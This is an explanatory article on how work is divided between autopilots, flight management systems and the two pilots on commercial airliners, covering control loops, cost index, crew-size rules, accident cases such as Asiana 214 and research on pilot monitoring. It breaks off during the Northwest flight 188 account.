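# Autopilots and pilots on commercial airliners: how the work is divided and why people still make the critical decisions

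## Who does what on an airliner's flight deck

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to reach or hold a target, such as an altitude, a heading or a programmed path. It flies a modern airliner for most of the journey. Two pilots choose its targets, monitor how it follows them, and take the controls when it fails or no available target fits the situation. A separate computer, the flight management system (FMS), stores the route, estimates the aircraft's position, predicts fuel and time, and passes targets to the autopilot. Autothrust, which Boeing calls autothrottle, sets engine power to hold a chosen speed or thrust.

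None of this equipment learns. An airliner's autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, which makes it a different kind of system from a chatbot. To hold an altitude, the software compares the measured altitude with the selected one and uses a fixed formula to decide how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The formula doesn't change from one flight to the next. Certifying a learning system is a different kind of problem because its behaviour comes from training on data.

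Autopilots are older than computers. The Sperry company built one in 1912 by connecting gyroscopic instruments to hydraulically driven elevators and rudder, and two years later Lawrence Sperry demonstrated it in Paris by flying past spectators with his hands off the controls. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic on autopilot, including take-off and landing. A single military flight is weak evidence about airline service, but it suggests that airliners still carry pilots for some reason other than moving the controls.

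### An ordinary flight

On a short airline flight, the two pilots are a captain and a first officer. Their ranks are fixed, but their working roles can change between flights. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the path and the other pilot's actions, and usually handles the radio and the checklists. The captain assigns the roles before departure, and the two commonly swap for the return leg, so a captain spends much of the working week monitoring while the first officer flies.

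The crew make many of their decisions before the aircraft moves. They load the route into the flight management system (FMS), enter weights and winds, and work out the take-off speeds. If any equipment is broken, the captain checks it against a list of items the aircraft may fly without and decides whether to accept the aircraft. Computers manage the engine start, and a pilot then steers to the runway by hand.

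Take-off is also manual on nearly every airliner. The pilot flying advances the thrust levers, keeps the aircraft straight and raises the nose at the calculated speed, while the pilot monitoring watches the engine readings and calls out the speeds. The crew can still stop on the runway until the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, after which they continue the take-off even if an engine has failed.

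Once the aircraft is at least a few hundred feet up, the pilot flying engages the autopilot and from then on flies mostly by turning knobs. When an air traffic controller clears the flight to 24,000 feet, for example, a pilot dials in that altitude, and the autopilot climbs the aircraft and levels it off there while autothrust manages the power. The autopilot's mode is the rule it is following at a given moment, such as climbing to a selected altitude or tracking the programmed route.

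The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines cruise as beginning once the aircraft is at its planned initial cruising altitude and a defined speed. Suppose a line of thunderstorms lies ahead during cruise and the controller offers a different route. A pilot types it into the FMS, which draws the proposed track on the map display. The autopilot keeps following the old route until a pilot presses a key to accept the new one. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before an important action takes effect.

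Meanwhile the autopilot holds altitude with a stream of small elevator movements, without anyone approving them. The pilots are "on the loop": they watch the altitude and can disconnect the autopilot if it drifts. An airliner uses both arrangements in the same minute, so whether a human is in the loop depends on the task and can't be answered for the aircraft as a whole. For some tasks, even "on the loop" overstates the pilots' role. The computers that meter fuel to the engines make their adjustments far too fast for anyone to follow, and the pilots see only the resulting engine readings.

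The FMS calculates the point at which the aircraft should start its descent. On typical airliners, though, the autopilot will hold the cruising altitude past that point unless a pilot has dialled in a lower one, which the pilots do once the controller has cleared them to descend. This can catch pilots out, but it is a deliberate design that requires a pilot to act before the aircraft leaves an altitude the autopilot can hold by itself.

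On the approach, the crew extend the flaps and lower the wheels, and the autopilot can follow the radio beams of an instrument landing system towards the runway. On the most common type of instrument landing approach, the pilots must see the runway or its lights by a decision height no lower than 200 feet. If they can't, they break off the approach and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. In decent weather, the pilot flying usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. In fog, the autopilot can land the aircraft and keep it on the centreline as it slows. Landings with no decision height need a fail-operational autopilot, which typically has three channels so that if one fails close to the ground, the others can complete the landing. After an automatic landing, the pilots switch off the autopilot and taxi to the gate.

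The autopilot can land the aircraft, but the crew decides whether it should try, based on the weather, the runway's equipment and any faults on board.

### What the pilots and the machines both rely on

The pilots' displays and the autopilot use the same few measurements. Forward-facing pitot tubes catch the pressure of the oncoming air, and flush holes in the fuselage sense the pressure of the still air. The difference between the two gives airspeed, and the still-air pressure alone gives altitude. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure attitude, meaning how far the nose points up or down and how far the wings bank. They also help track position, but that estimate drifts over the hours, so the FMS corrects it using radio beacons or satellites. Vanes on the side of the nose line up with the airflow to measure angle of attack. Airliners carry spares of all these sensors, but a blocked tube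 or a jammed vane can still give the pilots and the autopilot the same false reading.

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and people often confuse it with how high the nose is pointing. If an aircraft flies level with its nose 5 degrees above the horizon, its angle of attack is about 5 degrees (ignoring the wing's slight tilt relative to the body). If it keeps its nose there but sinks along a path 10 degrees below the horizon, its angle of attack is about 15 degrees, even though the view out of the window may have barely changed.

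The angle matters because of how a wing makes lift. A wing pushes air downwards and the air pushes the wing up, with a force

L = ½ρV²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing's area and C a number, the lift coefficient, that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle of attack. Speed enters as a square, so at half the speed the same wing at the same angle gives a quarter of the lift. To stay level while slowing down, the pilot or the autopilot has to raise C, which means raising the nose to increase the angle of attack.

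That works only up to a critical angle, very roughly 15 degrees on a plain wing. Beyond it, the air no longer follows the upper surface, lift drops, and the wing stalls, even if the engines are running perfectly. A wing carrying ice stalls at a smaller angle than a clean one. The remedy is to lower the nose to reduce the angle, which usually loses height. An autopilot holding altitude will keep raising the nose to maintain lift as the speed falls, which is one good reason for someone to monitor the speed.

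Designers have added defences over successive generations of jets, which EASA classifies by their equipment. For third-generation types such as the Boeing 737 and 767, EASA lists a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as the wing nears a stall, and a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward. The fourth generation, which dates from 1988 and includes the Airbus A320 and Boeing 787, uses computers to carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. EASA credits these aircraft with advanced envelope protection, software that stops or resists commands that would take the aircraft beyond set limits.

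An alerting system monitors the rest of the aircraft. Its computers check sensor readings for faults and show the pilots messages in order of urgency. On Airbus aircraft, an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure triggers a red warning and a repeating chime, which mean the pilots must act immediately. A fuel-system fault triggers an amber caution and a single chime, and a fault that only reduces the number of backups triggers an amber message with no sound. The Airbus system also lists the steps for dealing with many failures, and the pilots carry out most of them. However, engineers set the order of urgency in advance, and it does not account for how far away the nearest long runway is or what the weather is like there.

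### The captain's authority

In the United States, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must then send the regulator a written report if it asks for one. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also give the pilot in command full control, "without limitation", over the other crew members, including those whose jobs the pilot in command holds no certificate to do.

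European law is similar but uses the word "commander". The air operations rules on EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, require the airline to designate one pilot as commander on each flight, so the airline can give the autopilot tasks but not command. In an emergency, the commander may depart from rules, procedures and methods in the interest of safety. The wording is stronger than the American in one respect, because it says the commander "shall" take any action he or she considers necessary, which means the commander is required to act, not just permitted to. Britain kept this text after leaving the Union, and the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander* also gives the commander authority to issue all commands needed to secure the safety of the aircraft and the people in it.

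AIN (2018), an aviation trade publication, traces the captain's authority to maritime law, which made one person responsible for the ship, cargo and crew when they were far from help. Early aeroplanes had little need for a captain. According to AIN, the need arose with flying boats such as the Pan Am Clippers, which carried enough crew that somebody had to be in charge.

### From five people to two

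At one time, a long-haul crew could include two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Radio operators left as clear voice radio replaced Morse code and pilots could talk to controllers themselves. Navigators went next, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, when inertial equipment began to compute position without star sights. The flight engineer, who ran the engines, fuel, electrics and cabin pressure from a separate panel, stayed until computers could monitor those systems and alert the pilots to faults.

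That last cut caused a political fight in the United States. Early in 1981 the president set up a task force on whether two people could safely operate the new generation of jets, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993). The task force reported that July and recommended, among other things, that the FAA complete its criteria for judging crew size and keep them current. The new jets went into service with two pilots. European rules still require a flight engineer on any aeroplane designed with a flight engineer's station, so crew size depends on the design of the flight deck.

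*Criteria for determining minimum flight crew* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the work a crew must be able to handle: flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and command decisions. Navigators, radio operators and flight engineers used to handle three of these tasks, which are now divided between machines and the two pilots. The autopilot has also taken over much of the flight path control, but people still make almost all the command decisions.

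EASA's accident figures show no sign that smaller crews led to more deaths. The fatal accident rate was 3.0 per million flights for first-generation jets such as the Boeing 707, 0.7 for the second generation, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training all improved over the same decades, so the decline shouldn't be credited to smaller crews. But the rate probably wouldn't have kept falling if removing the flight engineer had made flying much more dangerous.

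### Why the law stops at two

For US airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a minimum of two pilots, one of them designated pilot in command, and that minimum was still in force in February 2026. One person cannot meet it by doing two jobs at once that each require a certificate. For flights at night or under instrument flight rules, the rules for navigating by instruments that airliners follow almost all the time, European rules require two pilots on every turbojet and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. On a long flight, another qualified pilot may relieve either pilot by taking over their seat.

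Some smaller commercial aircraft can be flown by a single pilot. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Composition of flight crew* requires operators of these aircraft to have a second in command only if there are ten or more passenger seats. European rules let one pilot fly small propeller aeroplanes on instruments after at least 50 hours of instrument flying on that type or class and extra training, which covers managing the autopilot if there is one.

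Much of the case for a second pilot on an airliner is that the first may become incapacitated. The FAA's guidance counts 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on US airline flights between January 1980 and July 1989, and in all of them the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. Over the same period there were 32 cases among smaller commercial operators, with 32 deaths, and 262 in general (mostly private) flying, with 180 deaths. The FAA attributed all 212 deaths to there being only one pilot. The counts aren't adjusted for hours flown, and private pilots face looser medical standards, so the figures can't show how often airline pilots would fall ill. They are strong evidence that the other pilot can take over safely when one does, though they don't show whether two pilots make better decisions than one.

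The same guidance has manufacturers of two-pilot aircraft demonstrate that one pilot can fly and land safely if the other is totally incapacitated at any point in the flight. One person can therefore already fly a modern airliner in an emergency. US design rules don't forbid a transport aeroplane built for a single pilot, but the FAA wrote in 1993 that it had been "reluctant" to approve one, given that accident record, and it still lists the document as active. The operating rule does bar airlines from flying with one pilot, so regulators would have to rewrite it even if a manufacturer designed a good one-pilot flight deck.

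## Setting up the autopilot and flight computer for cruise

The crew give the flight management system (FMS) the route, weights, winds, a cruising altitude and a number called the cost index, which governs speed. Most of the calculations that the FMS and the autopilot then make in cruise are simple enough to do by hand, but a person could not do them many times a second for ten hours.

### Holding an altitude

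The autopilot uses two control loops, one inside the other. The outer loop compares the aircraft's position with the path it should be on and calculates a pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) or a bank angle that will bring it back. The inner loop moves the control surfaces until the aircraft reaches that angle. It uses the elevator for pitch and mainly the ailerons, hinged panels near the wingtips, for bank.

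Both loops use the same basic equation:

command = gain × (target − measurement)

The gain is a number that engineers choose when they design the autopilot. If it is too low, the aircraft returns to its path slowly. If it is too high, the aircraft overshoots, corrects and overshoots again.

Suppose an airliner cruising at 450 knots should be at 35,000 feet, but sinking air has pushed it down to 34,940. If the outer loop commands 5 feet per minute of climb for every foot of error, the 60-foot error produces a command to climb at 300 feet per minute. The gains in this example are invented, but the resulting movements are about the right size. The aircraft's forward speed is about 45,600 feet per minute, so its path has to tilt upwards by 300/45,600 of a radian, or about 0.4 degrees. If the nose is 2.5 degrees up in level flight, the pitch command becomes 2.9 degrees.

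The inner loop now has a pitch error of 0.4 degrees. With a gain of 1.5, it moves the elevator by 0.6 degrees, and the nose starts to rise. The elevator movement shrinks as the pitch error shrinks. Real autopilots also subtract a term for how fast the nose is rotating, which keeps the nose from swinging past the target.

Once the aircraft has regained 30 feet, the same formula gives a climb rate of only 150 feet per minute, so the climb tapers off. If the aircraft responded perfectly, it would be about 22 feet low after 12 seconds and 3 feet low after 36. The pitch needed for level flight changes as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter, so autopilots also add up any error that persists and correct for the total.

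Raising the nose slows the aircraft, so autothrust runs a separate loop that compares the actual speed with the target and adjusts the engines. In cruise, the elevator controls altitude and the engines control speed. In some climbs and descents, the engines instead go to a high or low power setting, and the elevator controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot who loses track of which arrangement is in use can misjudge what the aircraft will do next.

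France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes a flight on which the autopilot held altitude while the aircraft lost speed. The thrust levers were at idle, and both pilots were looking outside for another aircraft. The autopilot's control loop worked correctly throughout, keeping the aircraft at 4,000 feet by raising the nose further and further. The autopilot disengaged only when the angle of attack became too high, at a speed 26 knots below the lowest the crew could have selected.

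### Estimating position

The aircraft's three inertial units use gyroscopes and accelerometers to estimate its position, but this estimate drifts, so the FMS has to correct it to follow a route. Satellite receivers usually give the most accurate position. Radio equipment can also measure the distance to several ground beacons at once, and the FMS calculates the aircraft's position from those distances.

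The FMS combines the sources according to how accurate each one should be. In its simplest form, the calculation is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K depends on the expected errors. If the prediction has a typical error of p and the measurement a typical error of m, then K = p²/(p² + m²). Suppose the inertial units put the aircraft 100 nautical miles along a leg, with a typical error of 0.4 miles, and a radio fix puts it at 100.5, with a typical error of 0.2. K comes to 0.8, so the new estimate is 100.4 miles, closer to the more accurate source. Its typical error is about 0.18 miles, slightly better than either source alone. That improvement depends on the two errors being independent and on the stated accuracies being right, so a sensor that gives false readings can still pull the estimate off.

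The FMS also calculates how far off its position estimate might be and compares that with the accuracy the airspace requires. If the aircraft is to one side of the route, the outer loop commands a bank towards the route and levels the wings as the gap closes.

### Choosing a speed

An airline pays for fuel, but it also pays for time, through maintenance, crew and leasing costs that rise with every extra minute in the air. Flying faster saves time and burns more fuel. The cost index sets the exchange rate between them:

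cost index (CI) = cost of a minute ÷ cost of a kilogram of fuel

If a minute costs $15 and a kilogram of fuel costs $0.50, the cost index is 30 kilograms per minute, so it is worth burning up to 30 extra kilograms to arrive a minute sooner.

Airbus' *Getting to Grips with the Cost Index* (1998) shows how a speed follows from this number. Let F be the fuel flow in kilograms per minute and V the ground speed in nautical miles per minute. Each mile takes 1/V minutes and burns F/V kilograms. Converting the time into fuel at the rate CI and adding the two gives

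cost per mile = F/V + CI/V = (F + CI)/V

The FMS calculates the speed that minimizes this figure. The table shows the figure for three speeds in still air, using invented but roughly realistic fuel flows for an Airbus A320. The last three columns give the cost per mile in kilograms of fuel.

| Ground speed | Fuel flow (kg/min) | CI = 0 | CI = 30 | CI = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 432 knots (7.2 miles/min) | 38.0 | 5.28 | 9.44 | 13.61 |
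| 450 knots (7.5 miles/min) | 40.0 | 5.33 | 9.33 | 13.33 |
| 462 knots (7.7 miles/min) | 42.5 | 5.52 | 9.42 | 13.31 |

A cost index of zero gives time no cost, so the slowest speed is cheapest. At 30 the middle speed is cheapest, and at 60 the fastest is, by a very small margin. Small errors in the cost index near the best value therefore add little to the cost of a trip. Larger errors add more, and Airbus calculated that getting the cost of time wrong by $5 a minute could raise the cost of a trip by 0.2% to almost 2%.

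Wind changes which speed is cheapest because V is speed over the ground. With the cost index still at 30, a 120-knot headwind makes the fastest of the three speeds very slightly cheaper than the middle one, since the aircraft spends less time in the wind. Airbus gives the example of an A340 flying 6,000 miles into a 50-knot headwind. With a cost index of 150, it arrived ten minutes sooner than at a fixed speed and burned 1,000 kilograms more fuel. At that index, ten minutes are worth 1,500 kilograms of fuel, so the faster flight was cheaper.

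Boeing's *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007) explains that the airline normally calculates the cost index and the crew enter it. Airbus expresses the index in kilograms per minute, while Boeing divides dollars per hour by cents per pound, so an Airbus index of 30 is about 40 in Boeing's units. Airbus found that some airlines adapted their values from other manufacturers' aircraft, and that flight departments struggled to get accountants to estimate what a minute of flight time cost. The FMS may therefore be optimising for a number that is little better than a guess.

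### Why this works well in cruise

Simple feedback suits cruise because little changes quickly. The A320 in the example weighs about 65,000 kilograms and burns 40 kilograms of fuel a minute, which is less than 0.1% of its weight. According to Airbus, the best speed also stays fairly constant through a flight at typical cost indices. The manufacturer has measured how the aircraft behaves at these speeds and altitudes, so engineers can choose gains that suit it. Several sensors measure the same thing, so computers can often reject a faulty one.

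Pilots also have time to correct errors. Airliners at cruising altitude are normally separated by at least 1,000 feet vertically, so an error of 60 feet is harmless. If the speed starts to drop, the pilots have miles of height in which to lower the nose and recover. But they have to notice the drop first, which is harder several hours into a quiet flight.

The FMS is limited mainly by the information it lacks. It stores the route but not the reason for it. If the crew have gone south to avoid a line of storms, the computer can calculate how much fuel a shortcut would save, but it can't determine that the shortcut leads back into the weather. It also has no information about a passenger who needs a hospital, or about forty people who will miss the last connection of the day unless the crew raise the cost index.

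The flight computer's forecasts also depend on people. On the Airbus models in the 1998 guide, the speed calculation uses the currently measured wind for the next 150 miles, then shifts gradually towards the wind a pilot entered. The fuel model describes a standard aircraft, so airlines enter a correction for the wear on each one. Jeppesen's *Your Aircraft Are Not Flying at Maximum Fuel Efficiency* argues that the gap between the model and the real aircraft still wastes fuel. The general point is sound, but Jeppesen sells software to close that gap, so its estimate of the problem needs independent checking.

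The FMS also cannot detect whether a pilot typed what they intended. It can reject an entry in the wrong format, but it will generally accept an incorrect entry if the format is valid.

### Entering and checking a change

Airlines deal with this by making an important entry a job for two people. The exact procedure varies, but a typical change of route goes like this:

1. One pilot types the new waypoint into the FMS but doesn't activate it yet.
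2. Both pilots compare the proposal with the controller's clearance. They check the waypoint's name, the direction and distance to it, and the new predictions for fuel and arrival time.
3. The second pilot confirms the change aloud, and one of them presses the key that makes it active.
4. Both watch the aircraft start to follow the new track, and one reads the autopilot's mode aloud from the display.

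Crews can change the cost index in the same way. Airbus recommends trying the new value on a secondary flight plan, a spare copy of the route that doesn't steer the aircraft, and checking the fuel predictions before entering it in the active plan. If the crew try several values in the active plan instead, the engines may speed up and slow down with each change.

The last step of the list, reading the mode, is the one that catches a target the pilot has set but the autopilot isn't following. On many aircraft, an autopilot holding 35,000 feet will stay there after a pilot turns the altitude knob to 37,000, until a pilot also selects a mode that climbs. The mode display, a strip along the top of each pilot's main screen, shows which mode the autopilot is actually in. Reading it aloud makes one pilot look at it and gives the other a chance to object.

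The crew of American Airlines flight 965 skipped the cross-check in December 1995. They were approaching Cali, in Colombia, at night, and wanted to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo. One of the pilots entered its letter, R, and chose the first beacon on the list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá. He activated the change without getting the other pilot's agreement, and the autopilot turned the Boeing 757 towards Romeo, away from the valley they were descending into. By the time the crew noticed and turned back, a mountain was in the way, and the crash killed 159 people. The flight computer had followed the entry correctly, and the pilots would have seen that the new track pointed the wrong way if they had looked at it before activating the change.

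### Losing track of the mode

In other cases the entry is right but the pilots misunderstand what the automation will do with it, which researchers call mode confusion. In a simulator study of this problem published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had experienced airline pilots fly a trip containing events designed to reveal gaps in their understanding of the FMS. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, and the gaps showed up mostly in unusual ones, where they could affect how well a crew coped when time was short. Because Sarter and Woods chose events likely to cause trouble, the study doesn't measure how often pilots get into difficulty on ordinary flights.

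Sarter and Woods also drew attention to modes that change without a pilot selecting them. An autopilot that reaches its target altitude, for example, automatically switches from climbing to holding that altitude. Other modes change as a side effect of something a pilot did for a different purpose. A pilot who selects a mode has a reason to look for its effect, but to notice these other changes, pilots have to know the rules for them and keep looking at the display.

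This kind of mode change contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul that hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The mode change happened during the approach, so the crew had far less time to notice it than they would have had in cruise.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them. The runway's radio glide path was out of service, so they were making a visual approach. Five miles out, they were about 400 feet too high. The autopilot was holding a chosen descent rate while the autothrottle held the speed.

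The pilot flying then selected flight level change, a mode in which the elevator controls speed and the engines provide the thrust to climb or descend to the selected altitude. He seems to have expected idle thrust and a steeper descent. But according to an investigator quoted by AeroSafety World, he had set the altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in preparation for a go-around, and had apparently forgotten it. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the engines began to speed up for a climb.

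The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777, overriding the levers in this mode puts the autothrottle into "hold", where it stops moving them. The autothrottle was still on but no longer controlled the speed. The pilot flying later said he believed it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that none of the three pilots noticed the change to hold.

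Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reprints the NTSB's account of what followed. The target speed was 137 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | about 1,550 | 172 | Pilot flying selects flight level change |
| 77 | about 1,400 | about 167 | Thrust levers reach idle; autothrottle goes to hold |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed passes through the target |
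| 19 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights show the aircraft well below the glide path |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed caution sounds |
| 7 | about 90 | about 110 | Pilot monitoring calls "speed" and adds thrust |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Stick shaker is active; speed reaches its lowest |
| 0 | – | 106 | Aircraft hits the seawall |

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its target speed but still slowing down. The engines were at idle and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700, so under Asiana's rules the crew should have gone around. Instead, as the aircraft sank below the glide path, the pilot flying raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further without added thrust.

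The low-speed caution did little to help the crew. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains that designers intended the caution to prevent stalls in cruise, where a crew has enough altitude to recover. On this approach, it sounded at about the last moment a go-around could still have worked.

The crew had had another chance to restore speed control. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws bars on the screen to show the pitch and bank to fly. Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This time the monitoring pilot left his on. If both had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots. A pilot would probably not guess that, and the NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not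 mention cycling the switches in this way.

The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late go-around among the probable causes. It listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing and Asiana had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. At the board's meeting, covered in AIN's *Asiana 214*, board member Robert Sumwalt said other 777 operators had told him that the hold mode was poorly understood. Investigator Roger Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody airliners since the 767 in the early 1980s.

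Three decades of service is good evidence that the hold mode rarely leads to a crash, but much weaker evidence that pilots understand it, because a crew who misunderstand it will usually avoid a crash if someone is watching the airspeed. The NTSB's interviews at Asiana also suggest that some pilots don't understand it. One instructor said the autothrottle would stay in its speed mode after a pilot pulled the levers back, another didn't know what it would do, and two gave the right answer. The mode did have a sensible purpose. Cox explains that on older models, a pilot had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly.

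The standard callouts might have helped. About two and a half minutes before the fatal mode change, the monitoring pilot read a new mode aloud, "V/S" for vertical speed, and the pilot flying answered with the rate of descent. Nobody announced the later change to flight level change. The NTSB thought the monitoring pilot probably missed it because he was attending to the flaps. A callout might not have been enough, since the pilot flying could have heard it and still not foreseen what pulling back the levers would do. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce the callouts and have its pilots fly by hand more often. Other NTSB recommendations (2014) asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle.

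Better training on one trap doesn't remove others, such as the one the FAA warned about in 2022 on the 777 and 787. If the selected altitude matches the aircraft's altitude on the ground, the system can go into altitude hold before take-off, and the flight director will then show a command to lower the nose just after lift-off. Boeing's manual described the behaviours involved but not this scenario, and the FAA thought some pilots might not know about it.

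## Watching the automation during a long cruise

Once the aircraft is level and following its route, the pilots mainly check that the automation is doing what they intended and that their intentions still make sense. The autopilot can hold every target exactly while the aircraft runs short of fuel or flies towards a storm, so the pilots also have to compare the flight with the plan, the controller's clearance and the weather.

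### What the pilots check

Practice varies between airlines, but a typical set of cruise checks looks like this:

| What pilots check | What they compare it with | Typical timing | Reason to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, altitude and autopilot mode | The targets they selected | Repeated scan, and after every change | A value drifts, or the mode isn't the one they chose |
| Position and track | The stored route and the clearance | At each waypoint and a few minutes after it | The aircraft turns the wrong way or drifts off the route |
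| Fuel remaining | The flight plan's figure for that waypoint | At waypoints, or about once an hour | A shortfall that keeps growing |
| Weather on the radar | The route ahead | Every few minutes near storms | A storm lies across the track |
| Weather at airports along the way | The minimum needed to land there | About once an hour | No usable airport within reach |
| Radio | The calls they expect from controllers | All the time | An unusually long silence |

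A pilot needs more than one number to check the fuel. Suppose an Airbus A320 should burn 1,200 kilograms between two checks half an hour apart, but the tank gauges have fallen by 1,400. If the meters on the engines also show 1,400 kilograms burned, the engines are using more than planned. If the meters show 1,200, then 200 kilograms have left the tanks without reaching the engines, which suggests a leak. Higher fuel use may call for a different altitude or speed, while a leak may mean landing soon.

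A pilot who sees something wrong says so aloud, and the pilot flying usually tries the smallest correction first, such as selecting the target again or choosing a simpler mode. If that doesn't work, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. These steps aren't difficult once a pilot notices the problem, but it is hard to keep looking for hours when almost every check finds nothing wrong.

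### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why watching automation is a poor job to give a person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants but takes some of its examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The designer can automate only the tasks he or she can specify, so the operator is left with the tasks that were too hard to specify and the job of watching the machine.

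The operator now has a harder job and less practice. Manual skills and knowledge both fade without use. An operator in active control also maintains a mental picture of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to build this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and is probably taking over because something unusual has happened.

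Bainbridge thought the monitoring itself was beyond human ability. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Abnormal conditions therefore have to trigger an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good control system can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as an autopilot does when it holds altitude while the speed falls.

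Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Airlines do more of this training than many industries, since they regularly bring pilots back to the simulator to practise failures. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training also has to teach general strategies for solving problems.

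This was an argument from psychology and industrial experience, and Bainbridge did not measure how well airline pilots monitor. Later researchers did.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

For *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and Jonathan Schooler, who studies mind wandering, had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a descent towards New York in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether his or her current thought was about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (planning ahead, for example) or something unrelated. The pilots gave 144 answers in all.

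The pilots chose how much of the descent to automate. When the flight computer managed the descent, 56% of their thoughts were about the broader flight, compared with 29% when they planned it themselves. This is evidence that automation gives pilots time to think ahead, one of the main reasons for having it. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 24 answers came from the less automated descents.

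Pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulated descent did not daydream more when they used more automation. Unrelated thoughts made up 18% of their answers at the higher level of automation and 21% at the lower. Daydreaming was more closely linked to how well the flight was going. Pilots who were on course to meet the next altitude and speed restriction reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who were about to miss it. The rate was 25% when nobody was operating the automation's controls. Casner and Schooler expected more mind wandering on real long-haul flights, because the simulated descent was short and demanding and the pilots knew researchers were assessing them.

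In their next study, *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had 16 pilots act as pilot monitoring in the same simulator for periods averaging 16.5 minutes. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. One of their duties was to make a standard callout as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine of their callouts.

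Pilots missed many of the callouts because they were busy with other tasks. They made 82% of the callouts that came due when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. However, they reported unrelated thoughts less often when they were busy, at 10% of the prompts compared with 43% when they had nothing else to do. Giving a monitoring pilot more to do may therefore reduce mind wandering but make missed callouts more likely.

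Pilots also reported unrelated thoughts more often when they were the pilot monitoring (41% of prompts) than when they were the pilot flying (21%), even though both were mostly watching the automation when it was at its highest level. Casner and Schooler suggested that the monitoring role may make a pilot feel less involved in the flight.

These results support Bainbridge's conclusion more than her explanation. Performance did not fall between the first callout and the third, although in laboratory studies most of the decline often occurs within 15 minutes. The pilots seem to have avoided that decline because they never stared at the instruments for long. Other tasks interrupted them or their minds wandered, and they still missed callouts.

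The lapses counted in the 25% were not necessarily dangerous, because a pilot may have seen the altitude without announcing it, and the autopilot, when on, could level the aircraft anyway. The other pilot was working for the researchers and volunteered no help, so the study measured one person's lapses rather than what a normal crew would have missed together. It also covered descents, when much more happens than in cruise.

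People often call this kind of lapse complacency, meaning that a pilot checks a system less because it has always worked. It may be a normal response to checks that almost never find anything, though the word suggests a character flaw. If an autopilot drifts once in a thousand hours, a pilot who looks at the altitude once a minute will make about 60,000 checks for each one that matters. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) goes further and argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. It is a commentary on existing theories and experiments, so it gives airlines a reason to plan for lapses but doesn't show how often pilots have them.

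### Northwest flight 188

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines A320 carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis flew more than 100 miles past its destination (FlightGlobal, 2010). According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the crew were out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes while the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet.

The trouble started at 18:57, when a controller told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back correctly. To switch to it, he had to select it with a dial and then press a button to activate it, and he probably never pressed the button. The captain was probably on a toilet break, with a flight attendant standing in for him under the security rules, so there was no second pilot to notice that the first officer hadn't called the next controller.

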